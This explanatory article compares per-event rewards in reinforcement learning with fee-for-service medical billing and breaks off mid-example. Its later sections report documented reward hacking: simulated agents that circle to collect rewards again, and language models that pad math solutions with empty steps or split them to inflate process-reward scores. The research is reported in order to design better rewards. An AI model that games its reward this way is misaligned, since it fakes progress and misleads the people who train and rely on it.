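# How paying agents per event leads them to split one accomplishment into many: evidence from reinforcement learning and medical billing

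## What does it mean to reward events rather than states?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The designer can reward events, such as closing a support ticket or completing a correct step of a calculation, or the state the program leaves behind, such as a customer's problem being solved. Health insurers face much the same choice in paying doctors, and a large part of American medicine is paid for by the event, with one fee for the office visit and another for the biopsy.

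A weakness of rewarding events is that a program or clinic can produce more of them without producing more of what the reward was meant to encourage.

### Agents, rewards and returns

An *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. In the *Introduction* to their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the example of Phil making breakfast. Phil walks to the cupboard, opens it, picks out a cereal box, then fetches a bowl, a spoon and a carton of milk. The kitchen is always in some *state*, with the cupboard open or shut and the bowl on the table or the shelf. Phil chooses an *action*, the state changes, and he receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Suppose the reward is 1 at the step when the cereal is ready to eat and 0 at every step before.

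One attempt from start to finish is a *run*. (Textbooks call it an "episode," a word that has a different meaning in medical payment.) The *return* is the total reward over the run, usually with later rewards counting for less. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define the return from time $t$ as

$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$

Here each $R$ is the reward at one step, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a breakfast that Phil finishes on the fifth step is worth $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, at the start of the run. If he finishes on the tenth step, it is worth about 0.39, so delay lowers the value even without an explicit penalty. With $\gamma = 1$, delay has no effect on the value. This is the usual setting for language models, according to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized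 Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. In the standard setup they describe, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the run is the whole response.

Training changes the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions leading to higher returns become more likely. The designer's intentions affect training only through the reward. If two behaviors earn different returns, training pushes toward the one that earns more, whether or not the designer intended it.

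### The vacuum cleaner

The classic example is a vacuum-cleaning agent scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. Russell and Norvig (1995) discuss it in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, and add in a footnote that some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. In a later edition, the agent cleans up the dirt, dumps it on the floor and cleans it up again. The chapter's alternative is to award one point for each clean square at each time step.

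A small example shows the difference between rewarding events and rewarding states. An agent acts for eight steps on a one-square floor with one patch of dirt. Collecting the dirt takes one step, and dumping it takes another.

| What the agent does | One point per patch collected | One point per step with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the dirt, then stops | 1 | 8 |
| Collects, dumps, collects again, and so on | 4 | 4 |

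Under the first scheme dumping quadruples the score. Under the second it halves the score, because the floor is dirty half the time.

A point per patch is an *event reward*: it pays each time a defined event goes on record. A point per clean step is a *state reward*: it depends on the condition the world is in, however the agent got there. The wording of a reward can be misleading on this. "One point whenever a square goes from dirty to clean" mentions only states, but it is an event reward, since the agent can dirty the square for free and collect the point again. (Charging a point for the change back would close the loop, which is roughly the idea behind potential functions, numbers that measure how much progress each state represents.)

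An event reward can also be harmless. Sutton and Barto describe a recycling robot that earns one point for each empty soda can it collects. In their model, its only high-level actions are searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one, and going to recharge, none of which puts a can back on the floor. If the robot could also tip its bin out in the hallway, it could earn more points by collecting the same cans again, as in the vacuum cleaner example. So an event reward is exploitable only if the agent can produce surplus events, which depends on the actions available to it as much as on the payment rule.

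A different problem with state rewards is that somebody has to measure the state. Russell and Norvig concede that it is harder to determine how clean a floor is than to weigh the dirt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of ways AI systems might go wrong, describes both kinds of failure. A robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may create more work for itself, while one rewarded for not seeing any messes may close its eyes.

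In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The reward tracked changes in the number of cells that a sensor did not read as dirty, with some extra guidance toward the dirt and the bin. The trained agent covered two of the patches with a rug and delivered no dirt to the bin. This is a single layout of a toy world, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are. It does show that an agent rewarded for what a sensor reports can learn to hide dirt from the sensor instead of removing it.

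### Why pay for steps at all?

One response to the vacuum cleaner example is to use an *outcome reward*, a single reward at the end of a run for the final result. Sutton and Barto recommend rewarding a chess agent for winning but not for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. But outcome rewards make long tasks difficult to learn.

One reason is that an untrained agent may almost never succeed. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right with probability 0.8, and any mistake spoils the result. The agent then succeeds in $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, of its runs. The rest all score zero, whether they failed at the first step or the last.

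It is also hard to tell which steps deserve credit or blame. Suppose a coding agent fixes the bug at step 12 but breaks something else at step 25. The final test fails, and a simple training method penalizes both steps equally. *TRCA* (2026) proposes a way to score the individual steps of language-model agents, because giving every action the same outcome reward hides which ones helped. The problem gets worse in longer runs, where a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks.

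This is the appeal of *dense* rewards, which give the agent more feedback than a single verdict on the whole task. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on real programming tasks, such as fixing bugs in open-source software. Before training, the model succeeded on 4% of the tasks. Training raised that to 4.2% when the model was rewarded only for passing the full set of tests, and to 22% when the reward was proportional to the share of tests passed.

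That is a strong case for finer feedback, but not for event rewards in particular. The share of tests passed measures the state of the code, so an agent cannot raise it by splitting one fix into ten edits. More frequent rewards also do not always help. Wang and Ammanabrolu compared three reward schedules in a text adventure game using PPO, a common training algorithm. The agent succeeded 41% of the time when rewarded about every ten steps, 29% when rewarded about every three steps (no better than before training), and 58% when rewarded at nearly every step. A second algorithm, RLOO, did equally well on the two denser schedules.

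Researchers can also get information about steps in other ways. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps the outcome reward unchanged but divides the credit differently, combining a judgment of the whole run with comparisons between steps. Process reward models instead score each intermediate step of a solution, and a designer who adds up those scores is rewarding each step. Yang and colleagues write that dense rewards can speed up training, but each added component gives the policy something new to exploit.

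### Fee-for-service

The medical counterpart of the event reward is *fee-for-service*, in which a provider receives a separate fee for each service it bills. Medicare, the US federal insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, pays clinicians this way in its traditional form. *Fixing Medicare Physician Payments*, an overview by the budget watchdog CRFB, describes how clinicians submit codes for what they did and Medicare pays them for each service. Each code on the fee schedule has a price. To set it, Medicare takes a set of weights for the service, adjusts them for local costs and multiplies the result by a dollar figure that it updates each year, according to *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians*, a guide from the health policy research organization KFF. *Physician and other health professional services* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that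 advises Congress on Medicare, reports that the schedule covered about 9,000 types of service in 2024. In reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto treat the calculation of reward as outside the agent, which cannot change it at will, whereas a clinic writes the record that triggers its own payment.

### Four forms of fragmentation

*Fragmentation* means increasing the number of paid events without a matching improvement in the result. There are four ways to do it, and they need different remedies.

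*Splitting* means reaching the same result through more, smaller paid events. If Phil earned a point for every trip to the breakfast table, he would carry the spoon and the bowl separately. A customer-service agent that earns a point per closed ticket could open three tickets for one complaint and close each of them. In billing, this is usually called "unbundling." *Bundling Edits*, a billing policy from the American health insurer Regence, gives the example of an upper gastrointestinal endoscopy with a biopsy, in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat and takes a tissue sample. A single code covers the whole procedure, so a provider who bills the examination and the biopsy under separate codes has split it. This kind of splitting may change only the paperwork, whereas Phil's adds a trip to the table.

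*Padding* is adding rewarded events that change nothing. A model that earns a point for each correct step of a mathematical solution could restate the problem, then note that an even number is divisible by two, and earn points for both. Both statements are true, so a check on correctness alone would not catch them. The billing equivalent would be a scan whose result could not alter the treatment. The *NCCI Medicare Policy Manual* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes a partial defense, which is to limit how many units of a service a provider can bill for one patient on one day. Such a limit can catch an implausible tenth unit but not a single pointless scan.

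*Repeating* is undoing a result, or letting it lapse, and collecting the reward for achieving it again. The standard example is the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt. A clinic would be repeating if it treated a wound, neglected the follow-up care and billed for treating the same wound when it reopened. This form is particularly hard to identify from bills because wounds also reopen under good care and neglected follow-up leaves no entry. The vacuum cleaner's dumping, by contrast, appears in a log of its actions.

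*Double counting* is collecting payment for a whole and again for its parts. A coding agent might earn a point for resolving an issue and another for each item on a checklist, even though resolving the issue consists of completing that checklist. In the endoscopy example, double counting differs from splitting because the provider bills the code for the whole procedure and also bills the biopsy. Medicare keeps a list of code pairs that it does not normally pay together. According to CMS, when a provider reports both codes of a pair for the same patient on the same day, the first is eligible for payment and Medicare denies the second, unless the provider adds a clinically appropriate modifier to the code.

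The phrase "without a matching gain in the result" matters in all four cases, because dividing up work is often the right thing to do. Suppose a coding agent earns a point for each change that a project accepts, and it earns twice as much by submitting two small changes instead of one large one. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #98* notes that small, focused changes make testing, debugging and review easier. If the reviewers understand the two changes better and catch a mistake they would otherwise have missed, the project has gained something, and the split is not fragmentation. It becomes fragmentation when the agent submits forty one-line changes, most of which make no sense without the others. A reward that only counts accepted changes can't distinguish these cases, because it leaves out what the reviewers and the project gained from the division.

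## When does splitting one accomplishment raise the total reward?

Whether a coding agent gains by submitting forty one-line changes instead of one large change depends on how the payment varies with the size of a change, and on what each extra submission costs the agent. Let $p(x)$ be the payment for one event that delivers a result of size $x$, and let $c$ be the cost of each extra event. The agent can deliver everything at once and earn $p(x)$. Or it can deliver $n$ parts whose sizes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ add up to $x$, collect a payment for each, and bear the cost of $n-1$ extra events. Splitting pays when

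$p(x_1) + \dots + p(x_n) - p(x) > (n-1)c.$

For a clinic, $c$ might be ten minutes of paperwork plus the risk that the insurer rejects the second bill. For a trained agent, $c$ includes only what lowers its return, such as a penalty per step or a delay to later rewards. Computing time and reviewers' annoyance don't count unless the reward penalizes them.

The simplest payment is a flat fee $f$ for every event, whatever its size. The left side of the condition is then $(n-1)f$, and the condition reduces to $f > c$ for any number of parts. If a customer-service agent earns 1 point per closed ticket and loses 0.2 points for each extra ticket, then splitting a complaint into three tickets gains 1.6 points and splitting it into thirty gains 23.2. The agent stops splitting only when the complaint won't divide any further or when the loss per extra ticket rises to at least 1 point.

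In text, creating an extra event can take almost no work. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) describes a method for training language models to reason more concisely. The method penalizes reasoning steps, which a program counts by looking for blank lines between paragraphs, so a model could lower its count by deleting blank lines without shortening the reasoning. If a designer used the same counter to reward steps, the model could add one by inserting a blank line.

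Many fees have a fixed part and a part that grows with the work, $p(x) = a + bx$. Splitting a job into $n$ parts brings in $(n-1)a$ more, because the growing part adds up to the same amount. Splitting is therefore profitable when $a > c$, where $c$ is the cost of each extra part. Suppose a physical therapist earns \$30 per session plus \$1 per minute, and each extra session costs her \$20 in preparation. A one-hour session pays \$90. Two half-hour sessions pay \$120, so she is \$10 ahead after the extra preparation. If the fixed part were \$20, it would only cover the cost of preparing for another session, and she would gain nothing by splitting.

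### Subadditive and superadditive payment

Suppose for now that an agent loses nothing by producing extra events. A payment $p$ is *subadditive* if a whole never earns more than its parts would earn separately, so that $p(a+b) \le p(a) + p(b)$. It is *superadditive* if the inequality is reversed. When the two sides differ, an agent gains by splitting under a subadditive payment and by merging under a superadditive one.

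| Payment for a result of size $x$ | One result of size 4 | Four results of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 1 | 1 | 4 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 2 | 4 |
| $x$ | 4 | 4 |
| $x^2$ | 16 | 4 |

A reward like the one in the last row would discourage splitting, but a coding agent would then hold back finished fixes and submit them all in one enormous change, which creates a different problem for reviewers.

Some payment rules encourage both splitting and merging. Suppose a project pays 1 point for any change of at least ten lines and nothing for smaller ones. An agent with a twenty-line change would split it in half, while an agent with two unrelated five-line fixes would merge them. Both would submit changes of the smallest size that earns the point.

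A payment that encourages neither must satisfy $p(a+b) = p(a) + p(b)$ for all sizes. This turns out to be very restrictive. Two equal parts give $p(2x) = 2p(x)$, and $n$ equal parts give $p(nx) = n\,p(x)$. The same reasoning works in reverse, so half a unit must earn half of what a unit earns, and likewise for every other fraction. If one unit earns $k$, a result of size 3/4 earns $3k/4$. A size such as $\sqrt{2}$ is not a fraction, but there are fractions as close to it as one likes on either side, and if the payment rises with size, the payment for $\sqrt{2}$ has to fit between theirs. That leaves only $p(x) = kx$, a payment proportional to size. (Without the assumption that payment rises with size there are other solutions, but they are so erratic that nobody would use one as a fee schedule.)

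When each event has a cost $c$, the same argument applies to the payment minus that cost. Splitting is worthwhile exactly when the parts, each earning $p(x_i) - c$, together earn more than the whole, which earns $p(x) - c$. The neutral payment is then $c + kx$, which is the therapist's contract with a fixed part of \$20.

Paying in proportion to the size of a result removes the gain from splitting it, but this requires a measure of size that adds up across parts. Many results have no such measure, since half of a bug fix may be worth nothing. Proportional payment also doesn't prevent padding. If an agent is paid by the number of lines changed, splitting a change doesn't raise the total payment, but adding useless lines does.

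### Sharing a fixed sum

Proportional payment has the same special status when participants divide a fixed sum, so that anyone who gains by splitting takes from the others. In Bitcoin, for example, the first participant, or "miner," to solve a computational puzzle for each new block of transactions receives a reward, so each miner's expected share is proportional to the computing power it contributes. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) consider what would happen under other rules in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*.

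Suppose shares were proportional to the square root of computing power. Two miners with 4 units each would each get half the reward. If one of them split into four accounts with 1 unit each, those accounts would together get two thirds. If shares were instead proportional to the square of computing power, two miners with 1 unit each, competing with a miner who has 2 units, would together get one third of the reward, or half if they merged. Chen and colleagues prove that the proportional rule is the only one that pays out the whole reward, charges nobody, treats miners alike regardless of name, and resists both splitting and a weak form of merging.

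The proof assumes that miners care only about their expected reward. Miners who dislike risk have a reason to pool their resources even under the proportional rule if one miner receives the whole reward for each block. Paying every miner a share of each block's reward removes that reason.

Economists found a similar result much earlier for bankruptcies, where creditors' claims add up to more than the money available. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) traces it to O'Neill, who showed in 1982 that only the proportional rule satisfies a short list of fairness conditions and never changes the total award when creditors merge or divide their claims. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, gives an example with 2 units of money and two creditors who each claim 2. Each gets 1. Suppose one creditor splits its claim into two claims of 1. If every claim gets the same amount,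 up to its size, each of the three gets 2/3, and the creditor who split gets 4/3 in total. If every claim instead bears the same loss as far as possible, the two smaller claims get 1/3 each, and that creditor gets only 2/3. Under proportional division, the creditor gets 1 with or without the split.

### Rewards for going in circles

The splitting condition compares two ways of reaching a result once, so it doesn't cover repeating, where the agent undoes a result to earn the reward again.

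Imagine a robot filling a dish rack that holds five dishes. It earns 1 point for each dish it places and can take a dish out for free. When the fifth dish goes in, the run ends and the robot gets a bonus $B$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. With four dishes in the rack, placing the last one pays $1 + B$. The robot could also take a dish out, put it back, and carry on like this forever. Taking a dish out pays nothing, and putting it back one step later pays 1 point, discounted to 0.9. The next point comes two steps after that, and so on:

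$0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots = \dfrac{0.9}{1 - 0.81} \approx 4.74.$

So finishing the job earns more only if $B$ is more than about 3.74. Even with a bonus of 3, three times the reward for a dish, the robot would earn 4 points by finishing the job and 4.74 by never finishing it.

The required bonus grows quickly as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, from about 48.7 points at $\gamma = 0.99$ to about 499 at $\gamma = 0.999$. With no bonus, looping earns the higher reward once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.618.

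The same calculation works for any loop. Suppose a loop takes $k$ steps, brings the agent back to the state it started from, and yields a discounted reward of $L$ on the way. Let $V$ be the most the agent could earn from that state without looping. Going around once and then carrying on is worth $L + \gamma^k V$, so the loop pays when

$L > (1 - \gamma^k)V.$

The right side is the reward the agent loses by delaying everything else by $k$ steps. Since the loop returns the agent to where it started, if one trip around it raises the total reward, so does the next.

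Padding is a loop of length one, so a filler step that earns $f$ raises the total discounted reward when $f > (1-\gamma)V$, where $V$ is the value still to come. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20 points still to come, any filler step worth more than 0.2 points does so.

With $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models, delaying a reward doesn't reduce it, so any loop with a positive reward raises the total. A larger finishing bonus doesn't prevent this, because the agent can repeat the loop and still collect the bonus. Suppose the dish robot has 100 steps left and four dishes in the rack. It can remove and replace a dish 49 times, then place the fifth dish on step 99, and earn $50 + B$ instead of $1 + B$. Limiting the length of the run caps this gain but doesn't remove the incentive to stall.

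The same arithmetic arises in imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for acting like an expert. In one common version, a second program, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's and rewards the agent at each step according to how expert-like its action looks. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, analyze an idealized discriminator that gives a fixed reward for every action the expert would have taken and nothing for any other. The agent can follow the expert until one step before the end, then alternate between a wrong action and a right one. This earns more than finishing when $\gamma$ is above about 0.618, the same threshold as for a dish rack with no bonus.

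*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the final step has a larger reward than the first. An agent moves from a first position to a second and then to a goal, but can also step back from the second position to the first. With $\gamma = 0.99$, stepping back and repeating the first move lowers the total reward only if the reward for that move is less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. The ideal discriminator in the example would give 0.3 for the first move and 0.477 for the second, a ratio of 63%, so the detour raises the total.

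Subtracting points at every step raises $c$ and makes loops unprofitable, but it also gives the agent a reason to end the run as fast as it can, by whatever means. One of the tasks that Jena and colleagues consider has four doors. Opening any of them ends the run, but only the red one counts as success. If the agent loses points at every step and gets nothing extra for the red door, its best option is to open the nearest door. A more precise repair is to derive the extra rewards from a potential function. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known bugs in reward design to extra rewards that were not derived this way.

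### Sums, averages and minimums

A designer who uses a process reward model must choose how to combine the step scores into a reward. Suppose a model writes a five-step solution to a math problem, and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Each correct step scores 1 and the wrong step scores 0. The model can lengthen the solution without fixing the mistake, either by splitting each correct step in two or by adding ten true but useless remarks.

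| Combined score | Original | Correct steps split in two | Ten useless steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is again a flat fee of 1 point per correct step. There are still good reasons to add up scores. *VeriGate* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, credits each step with its own score plus the scores of the steps after it. An early step then gets credit for the good reasoning it makes possible, and errors in individual scores tend to even out. But the sum favors longer solutions if steps usually score above zero and nothing offsets their number, and shorter solutions if steps usually score below zero.

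Averaging over the number of steps prevents this if every step is correct, since the average is already 1 and splitting can't raise it. But in the example the average rose from 4 out of 5 to 8 out of 9, because the single mistake became a smaller share of the solution. In general, splitting a step into two that each score the same as the original raises the average if that step was above average, and lowers it if the step was below. The best way to exploit an average is therefore to split the correct steps and merge the wrong ones. For example, a solution with four correct steps and two wrong ones scores 0.67. Merging the two wrong steps into one raises the score to 0.80, and splitting each correct step in two then raises it to 0.89, though the answer is still wrong.

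Using the minimum avoids this, because adding a step can lower the lowest score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues for the minimum on the grounds that the worst step determines the value of a whole chain of reasoning. It also notes that a minimum stays within the range of a single score, while a sum can grow with the number of steps.

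Splitting the worst step can raise the minimum, because two new scores replace the low one. Suppose a step makes a large leap and scores 0.3. Written as two smaller steps, it might score 0.7 and 0.8. The split may be a real improvement, if the leap was sound and a reader can now follow it. Or the leap may contain an error that the scorer no longer notices because it finds short steps more plausible. The minimum rises in both cases, so it doesn't show which one occurred. Using the minimum also gives the model a reason to leave steps out. If each step has a 5% chance of getting a low score, whether or not it deserves one, a one-step solution avoids low scores 95% of the time and a twenty-step solution only about 36% of the time.

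In practice Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the minimum, a weighted average in which low scores get much more weight than high ones. A setting called the temperature, which they set to 0.1, affects how closely it matches the true minimum. When one score is far below the rest, the match is nearly exact. When scores are close together, padding with higher-scoring steps raises the result again. One step at 0.8 and one at 0.9 give about 0.83, while one step at 0.8 and ten at 0.9 give about 0.88, although the worst step is the same.

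Dividing by the number of steps can also push a model in the opposite direction, toward writing a single step. Training methods usually subtract a baseline computed from other responses to the same question, so that only better-than-usual responses become more likely. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that subtracts the other responses' average score per step from the score of every step. Suppose that average is 0.3, and two responses each have a total score of 0.9, one written as a single step and the other as nine. The single-step response ends up at $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, while the nine-step response ends up at $0.9 - 2.7 = -1.8$ because the baseline is subtracted nine times. A model they trained this way learned to write one extremely long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring individual steps.

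### Paying for checks

Designers might also want to reward actions that usually go with good work, such as checking an answer before submitting it. Yi and Song (2026) study such rewards in *HARNESSMDP* for an agent's *harness*, the software around a language model that decides whether to look something up, call a tool, or draft, check, revise or submit an answer. They prove that a bonus for particular actions can change which behavior is optimal, and conclude that rewarding actions like checking or revising may favor unnecessary steps.

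Their proof uses a run with a single step and two possible actions. Submitting leads to a good result worth 1, and checking leads to a bad result worth 0. Without a bonus, the agent should submit, but if checking earns a bonus greater than 1, it should check.

This is a weak result, since it only shows that such a case exists. The case is also odd because the check ruins the answer, whereas the worry was about checks that are merely useless. A more realistic case is easy to build. Suppose the answer is already right and worth 1, and the agent may check it up to ten times before submitting. Each check earns a bonus of 0.1 and costs 0.02, so the agent does best by checking ten times, for a total of 1.8. Yi and Song's example needs a bonus greater than 1 because the bonus has to make up for a ruined answer. If checks do no harm, any bonus above their cost is enough, which is the flat-fee condition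 $f > c$ again.

In Yi and Song's experiments, forcing a check before every submission changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.3 percentage points across eight kinds of task. A flat bonus for checking would have rewarded every one of those checks, though they did almost nothing for accuracy. Yi and Song also trained a controller for the harness on final task scores, with no bonus for any action. On a set of retail customer-service tasks, it checked in only 17% of its runs, and accuracy rose from 34% to 52%. The controller may have changed other habits too, so checks needn't account for all of that gain, and each kind of task had only 20 test problems. For coding, the final score itself gave some credit for testing and checking, which makes that comparison less clean.

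## Have trained agents learned to split, pad or repeat rewarded steps?

Trained agents have learned to split, pad and repeat rewarded steps. The best-known cases of repeating are old and involve simple simulated agents. Padding is a familiar problem for researchers who train language models on scores for individual steps. The clearest example of splitting comes from one set of experiments with a math model.

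Most of these cases come from researchers who were trying to build something else and had to explain why it went wrong. Because the behavior was unintended, the cases are more convincing, but few of them include careful measurements.

### Early cases of repeating

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and gave it a small extra reward for heading in the right direction. The agent instead rode in a loop, collecting the extra reward repeatedly, according to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020). It spent about half of each lap heading toward the goal and was not penalized for heading away, so every lap earned some reward.

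Ng and colleagues passed on a similar story about robot soccer. Because possession matters in soccer, the designers rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

In the third case, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets reappeared after a while, and circled there, hitting the same ones repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it earned more points than it could have by completing the course.

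The bicycle, the vacuum cleaner and the boat are all cases of repeating a rewarded step, but they differ in how the result is undone. The bicycle had to ride away from the goal before it could approach it again, just as the vacuum cleaner has to dump its dirt before it can collect it again. The boat only had to wait, because the game put the targets back. A designer who checks only whether an agent can undo its own work would overlook cases like the boat's.

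These anecdotes can't show how often such loops arise, but they leave little doubt about the cause of each one, since anyone can watch the agent going in circles and count the points it earns.

### Padding a solution with useless steps

For a language model, the easiest extra event to produce is another sentence. An agent that uses tools could also pad its runs, for example by running the same test command again, but each extra event would take more time. Researchers often call a model's extra sentences "repetition" because they tend to be copies of earlier ones. Here they count as padding, since the model doesn't undo anything.

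Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe an early case in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that is tiny by the standards of late 2026, to solve math problems. A process reward model scored each step between 0 and 1, and the model's reward was

$5 \times (\text{1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0}) + \text{the sum of the step scores}.$

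Training also penalized the model for drifting too far from the original. With these weights, six useless steps that score 0.9 each earn more reward than a correct answer.

The model learned to write more and more steps. Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote headings such as "Understand pattern," "Establish formula" and "Solve," without doing what they described. These headings scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were only a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20, but they still added to the total. The whole response earned 146 points. Since no step can score more than 1, the model must have written more than 140 steps.

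Training on these scores made the model worse at math. The table gives its accuracy on MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer plus step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| The same, with the Clip repair | 30.3% |
| The same, with the Delta repair | 30.7% |
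| The same, with both repairs | 31.4% |

The runs differed only in the reward, and the number of steps rose sharply in the run that used raw step scores. Rescaling the scores to a standard average and spread only delayed the decline in accuracy, which was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

One likely reason the process reward model gave an empty heading a score of 0.98 is the way Gao and colleagues labeled its training data. They had another model try to finish the problem eight times from each step of a sample solution, and they labeled the step correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. The heading "Understand pattern" passes this test easily because it does no harm and a competent model can still solve the problem from there. A step can therefore be labeled correct without helping to solve the problem.

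Gao and colleagues also tested the reward without training a model. They padded correct solutions by adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a step from the middle. When they added up the raw step scores, the padded versions had much higher totals than the originals. This was still true when they subtracted a fixed penalty for each step, because each filler step scored more than the penalty.

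Their first repair, *Clip*, makes sure that no step can earn a positive reward. If $r$ is the step's score and $\eta$ is a threshold, the step earns

$\min(r - \eta,\ 0).$

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing, and a step that scores 0.6 loses 0.3. Padding therefore can't raise the total. The drawback is that the model has some reason to write fewer steps.

The second repair, *Delta*, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. Suppose a solution has four steps and the first three score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. They get 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8, for a total of 0.9. The later scores cancel, so the total always equals the first step's score, and adding filler steps after the first doesn't raise it. Each step still gets useful feedback, because training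 credits it with all the rewards from that point on, and apart from the reward for a correct answer, these add up to the step's own score.

Together, the two repairs beat the plain outcome reward by less than one percentage point on this model, so they mostly undid the damage. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger and more specialized models, up to 7 billion parameters, and the repaired step scores helped in nearly every case. But on the strongest model they tried, training with the repaired reward raised accuracy on MATH only from 83.30% to 83.38% when the model gave its single most likely answer.

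### Measuring the repetition

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of padding in *Linking Process to Outcome*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter math model, on the scores of several process reward models and tracked a "repeat score" for its responses. The score is the share of two-word sequences that already occurred earlier in the response, or the same share for three-word sequences if that is higher. A response that repeats no two-word sequence scores 0, while a line of five different words printed 100 times scores about 0.99.

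With two existing kinds of process reward model, the repeat score rose almost to its maximum and the reward rose with it, while accuracy fell. In one sample response, the model was adding the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence. It correctly found that the middle term is 9, which makes the answer 81, but then wrote 9 times 99. It started over and filled the rest of the response with lines like "Let's solve the first 9 terms," which eventually broke down into "Let9." In another, the model was given a problem about people who own diamond rings and golf clubs, and it wrote line after line asking for the values of an unrelated function.

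The repeat score is better evidence than a few odd samples, but it measures repeated wording, not surplus steps. A solution padded with differently worded remarks would score lower than an unpadded one that uses the same phrases throughout. Zhang and colleagues also report the scores only as curves over the course of training.

Their own remedy is to change what the reward model estimates. Let $h_t$ be the probability that a solution goes wrong at step $t$, given that it was on track until then. The reward for the step is

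$r_t = \log(1 - h_t).$

A step earns 0 if it is certain to keep the solution on track, and less than 0 otherwise. So a useless remark can earn at most 0, as with Clip.

This reward also favors neither splitting nor merging steps, as long as the estimated chances of error are consistent with each other. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of going wrong, so that it earns $\log 0.9$, or about −0.105. If it is written as two steps, each might have a 5.1% chance of going wrong and earn about −0.053, for the same total. The totals match because the chances of staying on track multiply, so their logarithms add. But a trained reward model may well rate two short steps as safer together than the long step they replace.

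In the experiments, this reward kept repetition under control. The model trained with it solved 77.8% of the 500 problems in MATH500, compared with about 72% for the two reward models that had led to repetition and 76.2% for rewarding only correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math competition, it solved 43.3%, compared with 30.0% for rewarding only correct answers, but that is a difference of just four problems out of 30. Adding a reward for correct answers to the new method lowered its AIME result to 33.3%, which suggests that a gap of this size can be mostly noise.

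When Zhang and colleagues replaced $\log(1-h_t)$ with $1-h_t$, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell to 71.4% on MATH500. The change raised the reward for a safe step from almost 0 to almost 1, so one would expect the model to write more steps. They don't explain why the responses became shorter instead. A positive reward for each step lets a model gain reward by padding, but which exploit it finds first also depends on the training method and on what the reward model scores too highly.

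### From 19 steps to 39

The clearest case of splitting comes from Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025). In *ScalePRM* they develop a way to train process reward models without human labels or known answers, and then compare several ways of turning the judgments into a reward. They also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after first teaching it to mark where each step begins and ends. One of the rewards was

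$0.4 \times \dfrac{k}{n} + 0.6 \times y,$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $k$ is the number that the reward model marks as correct, and $y$ is 1 if the reward model accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't. A badly formatted response earned nothing.

The average number of steps and the average reward rose together during training. Rahman and colleagues print two solutions to a problem that asks in which number bases above 9 the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. The solution from training update 80 has 19 steps, and the one from update 270 has 39. Both reach the correct answer.

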